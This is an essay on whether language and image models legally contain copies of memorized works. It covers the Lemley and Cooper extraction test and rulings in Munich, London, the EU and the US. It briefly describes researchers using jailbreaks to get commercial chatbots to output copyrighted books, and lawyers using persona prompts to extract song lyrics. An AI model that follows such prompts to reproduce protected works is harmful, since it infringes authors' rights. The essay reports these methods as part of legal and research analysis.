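Micro Star's CD contained only MAP files, which described the layout of each level in detail but included none of the art. The art came from the buyer's own copy of *Duke Nukem 3D*, and the buyer's decisions during play determined which parts of the level appeared and when. The judges compared the MAP files to a paint-by-numbers kit whose instructions specify where blue paint goes but don't contain any.

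FormGen claimed that the new levels were derivative works of its game. The Act doesn't expressly require a derivative work to be fixed, but the Ninth Circuit had held that it must have a "concrete or permanent form". Micro Star argued that the levels had no such form, since they appeared only while someone was playing.

The judges disagreed, finding that the displays were "in the MAP files themselves" because the files described them in exact detail. They said that sheet music describes a melody in the same way, and that nobody doubts sheet music can embody a melody. They contrasted the MAP files with the Game Genie, a device that let players enter codes to change individual features of a Nintendo game, such as a character's strength. Nothing in the Game Genie described the resulting display, and the changes vanished when the game ended.

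Lemley and Cooper use *Micro Star* to argue that a game infringes through its output, which copies elements that the computer holds in fixed form. They say that what a player generates "isn't in the game itself". The opinion only partly supports this. The judges expected FormGen to prove substantial similarity because the displays came entirely from its art library. But they treated the display as already in the files on the CD before anyone had played a level. When Micro Star objected that those files contained no art, the judges answered that the protected work was the story of Duke Nukem, and that a book about the character would infringe even without pictures.

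The case therefore gives some support to the view that a sufficiently exact set of instructions can embody a work. But it concerned derivative works, not copies, the instructions were exact, and the court was deciding only whether FormGen was likely enough to win to justify a preliminary injunction. What a file embodies can also depend on the software that reads it. The court noted in a footnote that if another game could use the same MAP files to tell a story about a mousy man killing saltshakers with paper clips, the files wouldn't incorporate FormGen's expression.

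Lemley and Cooper's broader distinction between ordinary games and generative AI is more persuasive. A player can do many things no one planned, but can't break the game's rules or take a character to a place the game doesn't include. A game's stored material limits the possible results much more tightly than a model's weights do.

### Planets nobody has visited

*No Man's Sky* is a harder example because its planets aren't made in advance. According to Lemley and Cooper, the game stores a known algorithm and a fixed base of content, then combines them with some randomness to generate a planet when a player arrives. The planets vary, and the information the game doesn't store comes from the random choices and the player's route.

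No court has considered whether the planets a game could generate are already fixed in it. Lemley and Cooper expect a judge would say that each planet is created when a player arrives and isn't fixed in the game before then. They add that the question is unlikely to matter in practice, because if a generated planet copied protected elements of the game, a plaintiff could sue over the output without settling whether the planet was already there.

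Their answer may depend on what "randomness" means. Many programs of this kind calculate their apparently random choices from a starting number, called a seed, so the same seed and location always give the same planet. If a game ships with a permanent seed, the contents of every planet are settled before anyone visits and are as predictable as compiled code. If the computer instead draws fresh random numbers on each arrival, two visitors to the same spot will find different planets, and it is much easier to say that nothing was there before.

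If predictability makes something a fixed copy, then a seeded game's disk might contain a vast number of landscapes that no one, including the game's designers, has ever seen. One could accept that awkward result, or one could say that a work has to exist somewhere before a computer can hold a copy of it. A memorized novel meets that requirement because its author wrote it before the training began.

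### Microsoft Word and the digits of pi

Microsoft Word is at the far end. A person could use it to produce all seven Harry Potter books. Word stores letters, punctuation and tools such as a spelling checker. Everything that distinguishes one book from another varies and comes from the person typing. Lemley and Cooper call it nonsensical to say that Word contains every work anyone could write with it.

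Samuelson made a similar point in 1986 about who owns computer-generated works. She argued that if programmers automatically owned everything their programs could produce, someone could put the English language into a prose-writing program and claim rights in every text it might generate. Lemley and Cooper apply the same logic to infringement.

Lemley and Cooper give two reasons for their answer about Word. One is that its components aren't protected by copyright, since nobody owns the letters of the alphabet, though they say their answer doesn't depend on this. The more important reason is how much information a person has to put in to get the work out. A name or address is enough to retrieve an ordinary file, but to get a book out of Word, you would have to type the whole book.

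Their other example, the digits of pi, is less obvious because the user only has to say where to look. Suppose we convert *Hamlet* into a string of 300,000 digits with a simple code for letters. If the digits of pi behave like random ones, that string should eventually appear, typically after about 10³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ digits. But a number that size is itself about 300,000 digits long, so giving the play's location takes about as many digits as giving the play, and the only practical way to work out the location is to have the text already. Tyler Cowen's toothpick, which "contains" a newspaper article if you measure it at the right point, has the same problem.

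A work isn't in a system in any meaningful sense if the user has to supply the work in order to retrieve it. This explains why a computer contains a book that a user can retrieve with a file name, which includes almost none of the text, but a keyboard doesn't contain a book that someone types on it. It also explains why a player's movements in *Scramble* didn't defeat Stern's claim, since they contributed very little of what appeared on the screen.

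The Act contains no such rule, and Lemley and Cooper don't say how much a user may contribute before the work stops being in the system. Their principle also measures information rather than effort. Suppose a model produces a 50-token passage of a novel once in a thousand attempts, and a user picks out the correct version. That choice supplies about 10 bits of information. If it would take 150 bits to specify the passage to a model that had never seen it, the user has supplied only a small part of that information, and the weights must supply most of the rest. The principle that Microsoft Word doesn't contain *Harry Potter* would therefore tend to imply that the model does contain this passage. A court would need some other reason to find otherwise, such as the effort of making a thousand attempts.

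## The paper's test: a model contains a work if the work is easy to extract

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work "if, and only if" someone can extract the work from it "with relatively little effort". They call this a functional answer because it depends on what people can do with the model, not on how the weights represent the text.

The test helps a novelist whose book comes out of a model at the first request, since the novelist wouldn't have to show where in the weights the book is. It also helps a developer whose model has memorized a book that is very hard to extract, because the model wouldn't count as containing the book.

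Lemley and Cooper offer the test as a tentative forecast of how judges will apply the current Act. They would prefer a different rule themselves, so showing that the test is bad policy doesn't refute them. The forecast would be weaker if the test fit the Act poorly or if judges couldn't apply it consistently.

Lemley's view has shifted a little since January, when he spoke to The Atlantic and treated a copy and a set of instructions as alternatives. Lemley and Cooper now say that Llama 3.1 70B stores instructions for generating the first Harry Potter book. They expect a court to treat instructions that dependable as a copy, or at least as "near-perfect blueprints" for one.

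### The premises

The prediction assumes that the storage format doesn't matter, which is the safest part of the argument. In 1908 the Supreme Court held, in *White-Smith v. Apollo*, that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the tune it played, because it was part of a machine rather than something people read like sheet music. Congress extended copyright to piano rolls the next year, and Cooper and Grimmelmann trace the current Copyright Act's broad definition of a copy to that change.

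Lemley and Cooper also assume that the mere potential to generate a text is not storage, since otherwise Microsoft Word would contain every book. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how to distinguish potential from storage. An e-book file has only the potential to display a novel until someone opens it, yet the law treats the file as a copy.

Lemley and Cooper's remaining premise is that "sufficient ease of generation" is evidence that the whole work is latent in the model and that the model isn't producing it by chance. If a model outputs the same three hundred pages whenever someone prompts it with a few words from the book, chance can't explain the output.

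That inference shows that a work that is easy to extract must have been in the weights. It supports the "if" in the test but not the "only if", because a work that is hard to extract may also be in the weights, as Lemley and Cooper insist. To conclude that the model contains no copy of such a work, they need a further step, which they take in a footnote. They say there that a system can hold enough information to generate a work without a copy of the work persisting in it.

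### Works that come out easily, and works that don't come out

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is the clearest case. Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the whole book from a few words, and repeating the query gives essentially the same text. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy, even though nobody can point to the part of the weights that holds it. They would say the same of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and of many works that the model has memorized less thoroughly, including some that come out only in fragments. Some of these works take several attempts to extract, so "relatively little effort" can mean more than one prompt.

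Lemley and Cooper's example of the other extreme is Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Many models don't output any significant part of many works they trained on, even after thousands or tens of thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper see no copy of such works in the model "in any meaningful legal sense", but they hedge this conclusion because they think later methods will probably extract more than today's can. Meta trained Llama on both novels, so the two cases differ because of how the training turned out, not because of anything Meta chose to do with either book.

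Lemley and Cooper know of no model that contains copies of everything it trained on. They say Llama 3.1 70B could not, because its training data is far too large to fit losslessly into the weights. So Kadrey couldn't win by showing that the model contains another author's book.

The test refers to a "work", but most of the evidence concerns passages of 50 tokens. If a model had a 95% chance of reproducing each of the 2,000 such passages in a 100,000-token novel, its chance of sampling the entire novel without an error would be 0.95²⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵. A real model would do better, because its probabilities tend to rise as it sees more of the book. But if a court required random sampling to produce the whole text word for word, even the Harry Potter book might fail the test. Beam search could produce it because it doesn't sample at random.

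A court could also apply the test to part of a book, since copying part of a novel can infringe copyright. Lemley and Cooper accept that a model might be a copy of only the parts that someone can extract. A model could produce some pages of a novel on the first attempt, others only after thousands of attempts, and others never.

### Works that come out only occasionally

The hard cases are works that yield a significant part of their text only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, with different results along the way. The formula for repeated attempts shows how wide a range this is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

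n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Probability per attempt | Where the figure comes from | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | The probability that Lemley and Cooper give for *Harry Potter* | 1 |
| 0.352 | A quotation from *The Great Gatsby* on Llama 1 30B | 7 |
| 0.001 | The threshold in the study of 200 books | 2,995 |
| 10⁻²¹ | The highest threshold in the comparison with newer books | about 3 × 10²¹ |

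Almost anyone would call seven attempts little effort, and 3 × 10²¹ attempts are infeasible. The case of 2,995 attempts is harder to judge. A short program can make that many without supervision, but it will generate about 150,000 tokens, more than our 100,000-token novel, to obtain one passage of roughly 37 words.

Extracting a whole book takes much more effort. If every passage of the novel had a 0.1% probability of being extracted on each attempt, extracting them all would take about two million attempts on average and produce a thousand novels' worth of text. The user would also need the book to write the prompts and to recognize the right answers.

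Lemley and Cooper think a model probably contains no copy of a work that is this hard to extract. They picture the model as an enormous decision tree that can branch at every token, with one path leading to the memorized passage and the others to different text. If the passage appears once in a thousand attempts, the other 999 texts weren't stored in the weights, and the model generated them on the spot. The same process produced the memorized passage, so on this view it seems wrong to treat that passage differently just because it infringes.

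Even if the model chooses among only 40 tokens at each step, the tree contains 40⁵⁰ possible passages of 50 tokens, or about 10⁸⁰, which is roughly the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model that fits in a data centre, or sometimes on one computer, can't store that many texts. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the "untapped potential" for generating a passage isn't a copy of it, and they compare what the model stores to a set of ingredients that someone still has to combine in just the right way.

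But they also give a good reply to their own argument. The memorized passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the 999 other texts has a probability of about one in 100 million. The passage is then 100,000 times more likely than any of them. If someone ran the prompt another thousand times, the passage would appear about once more, along with 999 texts that hadn't appeared before. Lemley and Cooper admit that this makes it "less clear" that the passage isn't a copy, although they still decide against calling it one.

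The reply seems stronger than the argument. A court that finds a copy on one branch doesn't have to find copies on all the others, because most of them match no existing work. The comparison with ingredients also fits a model's general knowledge of English, which can go into any number of texts, better than it fits weights that favour one passage by a factor of 100,000.

### The probabilistic jukebox

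Cooper and Grimmelmann had considered the same problem two years earlier and were more willing to find a copy. The Act defines a copy as an object from which people "can" perceive or reproduce the work. They wrote that one possible conclusion is that any chance of regurgitation is enough, since a user can repeat the prompt until the work appears, just as someone can roll a die until it lands on six.

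They thought there was "something to this view" and illustrated it with a probabilistic jukebox. When a customer inserts a quarter, the jukebox plays the selected record half the time and otherwise keeps the money and does nothing. They said it would be absurd to deny that the jukebox contains the recording. Even an ordinary jukebox occasionally fails because of a power surge, and a cosmic ray can corrupt a computer's memory while it plays an MP3.

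Cooper and Grimmelmann rejected the extreme version of the argument because even random typing has some chance of producing any novel. They required a probability high enough to rule out coincidence, and asked whether retrieval "reliably works enough of the time", which is a question of degree.

Lemley and Cooper address the standard that came with the jukebox, though they don't discuss the jukebox itself. They agree that ruling out coincidence is the right way to show memorization, but deny that it is enough to show that the model contains a copy. Cooper therefore now treats memorization as necessary but not sufficient for a copy.

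The jukebox shows that a machine can contain a copy even if it plays it unreliably. But everyone agrees that the jukebox contains a record, while people dispute whether a model contains anything comparable. Also, when a model fails to reproduce a work, it writes something else instead of staying silent as the jukebox does. A closer analogy would be a jukebox that plays the chosen record once in a thousand times and otherwise improvises a new tune. If you opened it and found the record, you would still say that it contained the song.

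Nobody can find a record of a work by inspecting a model, so the nearest substitute is to compare the model's behavior on a passage with its behavior on matched text it has never seen. This can show that the weights hold information specific to that passage. Whether that information is enough like a record is a legal question that experiments can't answer.

Cooper and Grimmelmann reject an argument from another part of the Act that might seem to help Lemley and Cooper. The section that lets courts impound infringing goods lists copies separately from articles used to make copies, such as plates, moulds, master tapes and film negatives, so a model could arguably be an article for making copies without being a copy itself. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a negative or a master tape is a copy too. They find it hard to imagine a court excusing someone who sold a copyrighted photograph as a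 negative instead of a print.

### Why one in a thousand may be easy

The number of random attempts a passage takes can badly overstate how hard it is to extract. Suppose the model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 87.1%, so the whole passage has a probability of about 0.1%. A user who samples from the model needs 2,995 attempts to be 95% sure of getting the passage. But the correct token is the most probable one at every step, so greedy decoding produces the passage every time.

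Beam search can do the same for many passages on which greedy decoding fails. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimate that one such method takes about as much computation as 20 random samples. For a passage like this, changing the decoding rule reduces the computation by a factor of about 150 without changing the weights.

A memorized passage stays hard to extract if the model gives a quite different continuation a higher probability. If the more probable continuation differs from the passage by only a word or two, beam search may return it instead, but a court would probably still treat it as a copy. The 999 "failures" in the decision-tree argument may include such near-copies. Lemley and Cooper say in a footnote that their argument assumes there are none, and that near-verbatim extraction makes more works look easy to extract, like *Harry Potter*.

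Lemley and Cooper also define the hard cases more carefully in their footnotes than in the main text. In the main text, their standard example of a work that is hard to extract is one extracted once in a thousand attempts. In the footnotes, a work is hard to extract if a method like beam search fails to recover it, and such a method may recover a passage with a probability of one in a thousand. The footnotes' definition is better, and it leaves fewer works for which the decision-tree argument matters.

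### The same weights, a different answer

Lemley and Cooper write that memorized data is in the weights whether or not anybody can extract it. But their legal answer depends on extraction, and they say that answer will vary with "the state of the art of extraction research".

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2024, when the best known method needs 3,000 attempts to extract a page of a certain novel. In 2026 a researcher publishes a method that needs only one attempt. The model's weights haven't changed. Either the model became a copy of the page in 2026, or it had been one since 2024 and nobody could prove it.

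If the model became a copy in 2026, the developer would have made no copy when it trained the model but would later have one on its disks because a stranger published something. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, under which fixation depends on what an object embodies and how stable the embodiment is.

If the model has been a copy since 2024, the new method only provides better evidence of that, just as scans let scholars read text that was already in the Vesuvius scrolls. Lemley and Cooper sometimes write this way, as when they call the question "an evidentiary one". The Act also supports this reading, because it includes machines "later developed" among those that may help people perceive a work. Cooper and Grimmelmann inferred that a model can be a copy today even if the technique for extracting the work doesn't exist yet.

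But if extraction is only evidence, the "only if" in the test is hard to defend. A matched comparison can provide strong evidence that a passage is in the weights, even when the passage is far too improbable for anyone to extract. A court that cared only about what the weights contain would have no reason to ignore that evidence. Findings that a model contains no copy would also be provisional. The developer of a model that seems not to contain *Sandman Slim* could never rule out that a better method would find it there.

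The best defence of the "only if" is probably the Act's requirement that an embodiment be "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to reproduce the work. One could argue that a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts isn't stable enough. This would give the statute's own reason for considering the effort of extraction, even if the information is in the model.

But the instability comes from the sampling, not from the weights. Many programs have a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before the program picks a token. At a very high temperature, even a thoroughly memorized book comes out as nonsense. Cooper and Grimmelmann say it would make no sense to conclude that the model had memorized less of it.

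The sampling isn't truly random, because it normally starts from a number called a seed. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the same prompt with the same seed gives the same output, apart from small differences between machines. Someone who needs 2,995 attempts to find a passage can therefore write down the seed that worked and usually get the passage again on the first try, about as easily as retrieving a file. If that person publishes the prompt and the seed, other people with the same model and a similar setup can do it too.

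### Whose effort counts

A court applying the test would have to decide who is trying to extract the work and with what resources. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues leave such choices to the researcher. That works well in science, where another team can make different choices and report the results. A judge has to settle on one set of choices, and that may decide the case.

The plaintiff's expert would want to run the bare model with beam search, using long passages from the book as prompts. The developer would prefer to test what a chatbot returns when an ordinary customer asks for a chapter. These tests could easily give opposite results for the same weights.

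Commercial products also differ. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues extracted books from four of them, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They needed jailbreaks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. If using a jailbreak counts as significant effort, a developer could improve its legal position by training a model to refuse, without removing anything the model had memorized. Rewarding this may be sensible, since refusals make leaks less likely. But refusals have little to do with whether the weights contain the book, and they wouldn't help much with an open-weight model, because users can train them away.

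Fine-tuning raises a further problem because it changes the weights. Lemley and Cooper note that a fine-tuned model is no longer the one the company offers to the public. Its output may show what the original model had memorized, but fine-tuning presumably counts as part of the effort needed to extract a work, and a court would have to decide how much effort it represents.

The money spent on extracting a work is also a measure of the effort required. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, complains that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the fine-tuning study that prospective plaintiffs want to cite, doesn't report what its experiments cost. This omission is a flaw in the research, and under the functional test it would also leave the plaintiffs missing evidence on how easy the works are to extract, which they would have to prove.

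A court could avoid some of these disputes by limiting how much of the book the user may supply, for example to a title or an opening sentence. It would still have to decide how many attempts to allow.

The number of users also complicates the test. A passage with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing is tedious for one person to extract. But a service that receives a million prompts, each with that chance of producing the passage, will produce it about a thousand times, even if nobody tries twice. Most users won't type in the right fifty tokens, so the relevant number is how many suitable prompts the service receives, not how many users it has. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, scale makes no practical difference, because even a service that received a billion suitable prompts a day would produce the passage only about once every 2.7 billion years.

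If the test added up everyone's attempts, however, the same file of weights might count as containing a copy of a novel when a popular service ran it but not when a student ran it on a single computer. The number of users affects how many infringing outputs a service is likely to produce, but it can't change what is in the model.

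## How courts have answered so far

Lemley and Cooper predict what US judges will do, but two European courts had already ruled on the question in November 2025. On November 4, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. A week later, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held that two of OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics.

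### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and the children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". GEMA claimed that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics inside GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and again when ChatGPT displayed them to users.

OpenAI had trained both models on the lyrics. To show that the models had memorized them, GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for each song's lyrics by title, then for the chorus or a particular verse. Some of these tests used custom versions of the chatbot with web search switched off. The lawyers had told each version that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. The chatbot returned the lyrics in somewhat altered form.

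According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorization by comparing the original work with the output of a simple prompt. The judges ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, as PwC's *LG München* explains. The court's reasoning is a rough version of Cooper and Grimmelmann's inference from a model's output to what its weights contain, since a song's title supplies almost none of its lyrics.

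The claim rested on section 16 of the German Copyright Act, the right of reproduction. EU law defines this right to cover direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court found a reproduction because the lyrics were physically fixed in the model and people could perceive them indirectly, with technical help. Nobody had to identify a separate block of data that held a song. According to CMS's summary, it was irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

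The US Act also requires fixation and perception with the aid of a machine, so the same reasoning could apply in the US. But the headnotes set no minimum for how reliably a model must output a work, and Lemley and Cooper expect US cases to depend on that question.

OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied the exception to copies made while assembling the training data but not to the training itself.

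The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in the chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and declared the company liable for damages, without yet setting an amount. The order doesn't require OpenAI to destroy either model. To enforce the two injunctions before the judgment became final, GEMA had to put up €200,000 in security for each. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

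*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, objects that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as enough, even without a physical copy in the model. But according to the headnotes, the court did require physical fixation and located it in the parameters. The disagreement is over whether numbers that yield the lyrics on request count as a physical embodiment of them, which is much the same dispute as that over Cooper and Grimmelmann's file metaphor.

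### Photographs in London

The judge decided only part of Getty's original case against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty had also complained about the training and the outputs, but by trial it accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned both claims, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

That left secondary infringement, under sections 22 and 23 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act. These sections apply to someone who imports or distributes an "article" that is an "infringing copy", knowing or having reason to believe that it is one (Popple and Acton, 2026). An example would be knowingly importing pirated books.

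In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights would have infringed Getty's copyright if Stability had done so in the UK. Burges Salmon points out that Getty didn't claim the model stored copies of its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Getty's argument, holding that an article can't be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. On the evidence, according to Adde (2026), the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's works.

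Lemley and Cooper quote a passage of the judgment stating that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of billions of training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. This fairly describes the typical image, but not exceptions such as the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. Because Getty hadn't alleged that the model stored any of its pictures, the judge had no reason to look for exceptions among them.

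Getty won nothing on copyright, although the judge found limited past trade mark infringement. Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* reports that in December 2025 she let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she called "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers might differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing, which the Court of Appeal had scheduled for the week of November 9, 2026.

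If Getty wins the appeal, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK even if it has memorized nothing. That rule would be much broader than the Munich court's, and broader than any rule Lemley and Cooper expect in the United States.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the law, mainly related to where the training took place, explain part of the contrast. Getty had to rely on rules about imported articles because Stability had trained its model abroad. GEMA didn't, because OpenAI kept its models on servers in several places in Europe, including Germany. If the weights contained the lyrics, there was a copy in Germany wherever the training had happened. But both courts asked whether the model stored the works, and they gave different answers.

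At least in Munich, using a diffusion model doesn't prevent a court from finding that a system contains a copy. GPT-4 predicts tokens one at a time, while Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. Suno, a music generator, combines a token-predicting model with a diffusion model. On July 31, 2026, the Munich court prohibited Suno from reproducing five songs and the chorus of a sixth in Germany by storing them "in the form of parameters or other data structures" (LG München I, 2026).

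Suno trained its models in the United States on recordings it extracted from YouTube, but stored the models on servers in Germany for its German users. The injunction also bars Suno from copying the songs in the United States for training.

The evidence explains most of the difference between the two judgments. GEMA had matching output for all nine songs, whereas Getty didn't allege that its photographs were in the weights. So both judgments can be right on their own facts. The English ruling doesn't establish that an image generator can never contain a copy, and nobody knows how the judge would have ruled if the model had reproduced a photograph on request.

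The Suno judgment also bears on Lemley and Cooper's argument about probability. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, GEMA argued that any variation in the output comes from the decoding rule, which OpenAI chose and could change, not from the model. The court's statement of facts in the Suno case likewise describes the neural networks as deterministic. On this view, varying output is no reason to doubt that a work is fixed in the weights. Lemley and Cooper think otherwise about works that a model rarely outputs.

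### The EU's Court of Justice

The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, has not yet ruled in *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the Gemini chatbot's answers. A Hungarian court asked for guidance on both points.

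On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave a non-binding opinion. According to the court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. He considered these hypothetical, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. In case the judges answer them anyway, he added that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works.

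In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) also discusses "the trained model in itself" when he considers the acts of reproduction that training involves. But he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

If the judges follow Szpunar's advice, they will rule only on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can fetch a news article from the web while answering a question, so it can reproduce an article that its weights don't contain. He thinks reproducing an article this way may infringe a publisher's rights if, for example, the chatbot gets around a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. Such a judgment could leave the Munich court's main holding in place.

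Szpunar's view of training is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's, but it might not protect OpenAI, because an exception for training wouldn't necessarily cover a copy that remains in the finished model. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the Munich court relied on this distinction, reasoning that memorized lyrics serve no continuing "mining" function. The exception also lets rightsholders opt out, and GEMA had published an opt-out on its website.

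### The United States

Like Getty's argument, the first one American plaintiffs made against the model itself depended on how the developer had made it. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* alleged that Meta's Llama models were infringing derivative works because the models couldn't function without the expressive information taken from their books. The artists in *Andersen* made a similar claim about Stable Diffusion.

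If that argument were right, it would apply equally to every work in the training data. Llama 3.1 70B would be as much a derivative work of *Sandman Slim*, which it apparently can't reproduce, as of the first Harry Potter book, which it can.

The claims failed because a derivative work, like a copy, must be substantially similar to the original. Lemley and Cooper trace this rule to *Litchfield v. Spielberg*, a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision. Without the rule, they write, plaintiffs could use the right to make derivative works as an "end-run" around the limits on the right to make copies.

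Courts have also rejected blanket claims that a model's output infringes. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California court dismissed a claim that everything OpenAI's models produced was an infringing derivative work. A New York court dismissed a similar claim in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs* in May 2026.

These rulings do not rule out the narrower claim that a model contains a copy of a particular book because it has memorized that book. A plaintiff could use extraction to show the similarity that was missing in *Kadrey* and *Andersen*. The *Andersen* court later allowed an amended claim about the model's contents to proceed.

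The large group of cases against OpenAI in New York could eventually raise the question of whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorized. In 2025 the court refused to dismiss claims that some of the models' output was substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. The parties have since asked the court to rule on fair use, and it had not done so when Rijo reported on the case on November 2, 2026.

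A ruling on fair use might not settle whether the models are copies. But in its complaint, The New York Times also asks the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that "incorporate Times Works". To grant that request, the court would probably have to decide what it means for a model to incorporate an article.

### The functional test applied to these cases

Lemley and Cooper don't work through the European cases under their own test, so the following application is not theirs.

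A US court using the functional test would probably find copies of the lyrics in OpenAI's models, as the Munich court did in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA's lawyers needed only a song's title and a few ordinary questions to get the lyrics. Small changes to the lyrics wouldn't matter if the output was still substantially similar. The lawyers also tested the product rather than the model alone, so the lyrics came out despite whatever filters OpenAI had.

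The Suno case is harder. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Schlager" (German pop), but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The claim concerned the music, so the prompt didn't simply supply the work. They entered the same prompt four times for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno makes two recordings each time, so this produced 8 and 352 recordings.

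GEMA said that it chose the most striking example for each song and that other recordings infringed too, so the totals are an upper limit on the effort required. If only one of the 352 recordings had resembled "Atemlos", the song would be like one of Lemley and Cooper's hard cases, in which a work appears only after hundreds of varied attempts. Even then, the recordings would cost little, because Suno charges $10 a month for 500 songs.

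Choosing the best of 352 recordings also makes a chance resemblance more likely. The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues recommend would help show how close a resemblance chance could produce. A tester could enter the lyrics of a similar song released after the model was trained, generate 352 recordings, and see how closely the best one matches that song's tune.

The functional test, applied to the evidence in *Getty*, gives the same result the English court reached, because Getty offered no proof that anyone could extract its photographs with little effort. But that result would cover only those photographs. Someone who could retrieve a picture by typing the name of the person in it, as researchers did with a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, would have a good argument that Stable Diffusion contains a copy of that picture.

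## What would follow if a model is an infringing copy

If a US court found that a model's weights contain a copy of a photograph or a novel, the developer would be liable for infringement unless the copyright owner had permitted the copying or a defence or exception applied. The plaintiff wouldn't have to show that anyone had ever seen the model output the work, because under the Copyright Act it is enough that someone could reproduce it from the model.

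Lemley and Cooper cite several appellate decisions that support the view that a copy can infringe even if it is never sold or used. In *Walker v. University Books* (1979), the Ninth Circuit said that a copy may infringe even if it is only an "inchoate representation" of a product that someone plans to sell. In *Thoroughbred Software v. Dice* (2007), the Sixth Circuit calculated damages for copies of software that nobody had used.

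Some lawyers have argued that a copy should count only if it communicates the work to someone. Courts have generally rejected this argument, but it keeps returning. The Ninth Circuit came closer to accepting it in 2013, when it remarked in *UMG Recordings v. Shelter Capital* that merely storing material no one can access is unlikely to infringe. The remark wouldn't help a developer much under the functional test, because a model from which nobody can extract a work wouldn't contain a copy of it anyway.

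### When only part of a work is in the model

A plaintiff would only need to show that the model had memorized a part of the work containing more than a trivial amount of protected expression. This greatly increases the number of works at stake. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only a few of the 200 tested books almost completely, but it had memorized more than 10% of many others, equivalent to over 30 pages of a 300-page novel.

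The plaintiff must own the copyright in the memorized part, however. A memorized copyright notice doesn't infringe, and neither does a bare fact or a passage that the author quoted from someone else. Coates, for example, couldn't sue over the King James Bible verses that Phi 4 could reproduce. A court would have to look at which passages a model had memorized, not only how much.

### Why open-weight models are more exposed

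If the weights contain a copy of a novel, anyone who copies the weights also copies the novel. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic doubtless keep many copies of each model on their own machines, and each copy might infringe, but the companies don't distribute them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for other people to copy, and those people might infringe too. A company that downloaded a Llama model only to sort customer complaints would still be copying every novel in the weights.

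Copyright owners also have a separate right to distribute copies. Cooper and colleagues illustrate what this could mean for Llama 3.1 70B, which users downloaded 105,029 times in May 2025 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Downloads had been much higher when the model was new, so they assume a total of one million and call that conservative. If the model contains *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, those would be one million potentially infringing distributions of the novel. The same would go for every other copyrighted book of which the model had memorized more than a trivial amount. (Some of the downloads presumably took place outside the United States, where US copyright law might not apply.)

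Lemley and Cooper think the extra liability for open-weight developers follows from a strict application of the law but makes little sense as policy. They see no reason to consider a model more harmful merely because its developer shares the weights. An open-weight developer can't recall a model or add a filter after discovering that it recites a novel, which could be a reason to treat open models differently. But that reason concerns the model's output, and the extra liability would apply even if the model never output the novel.

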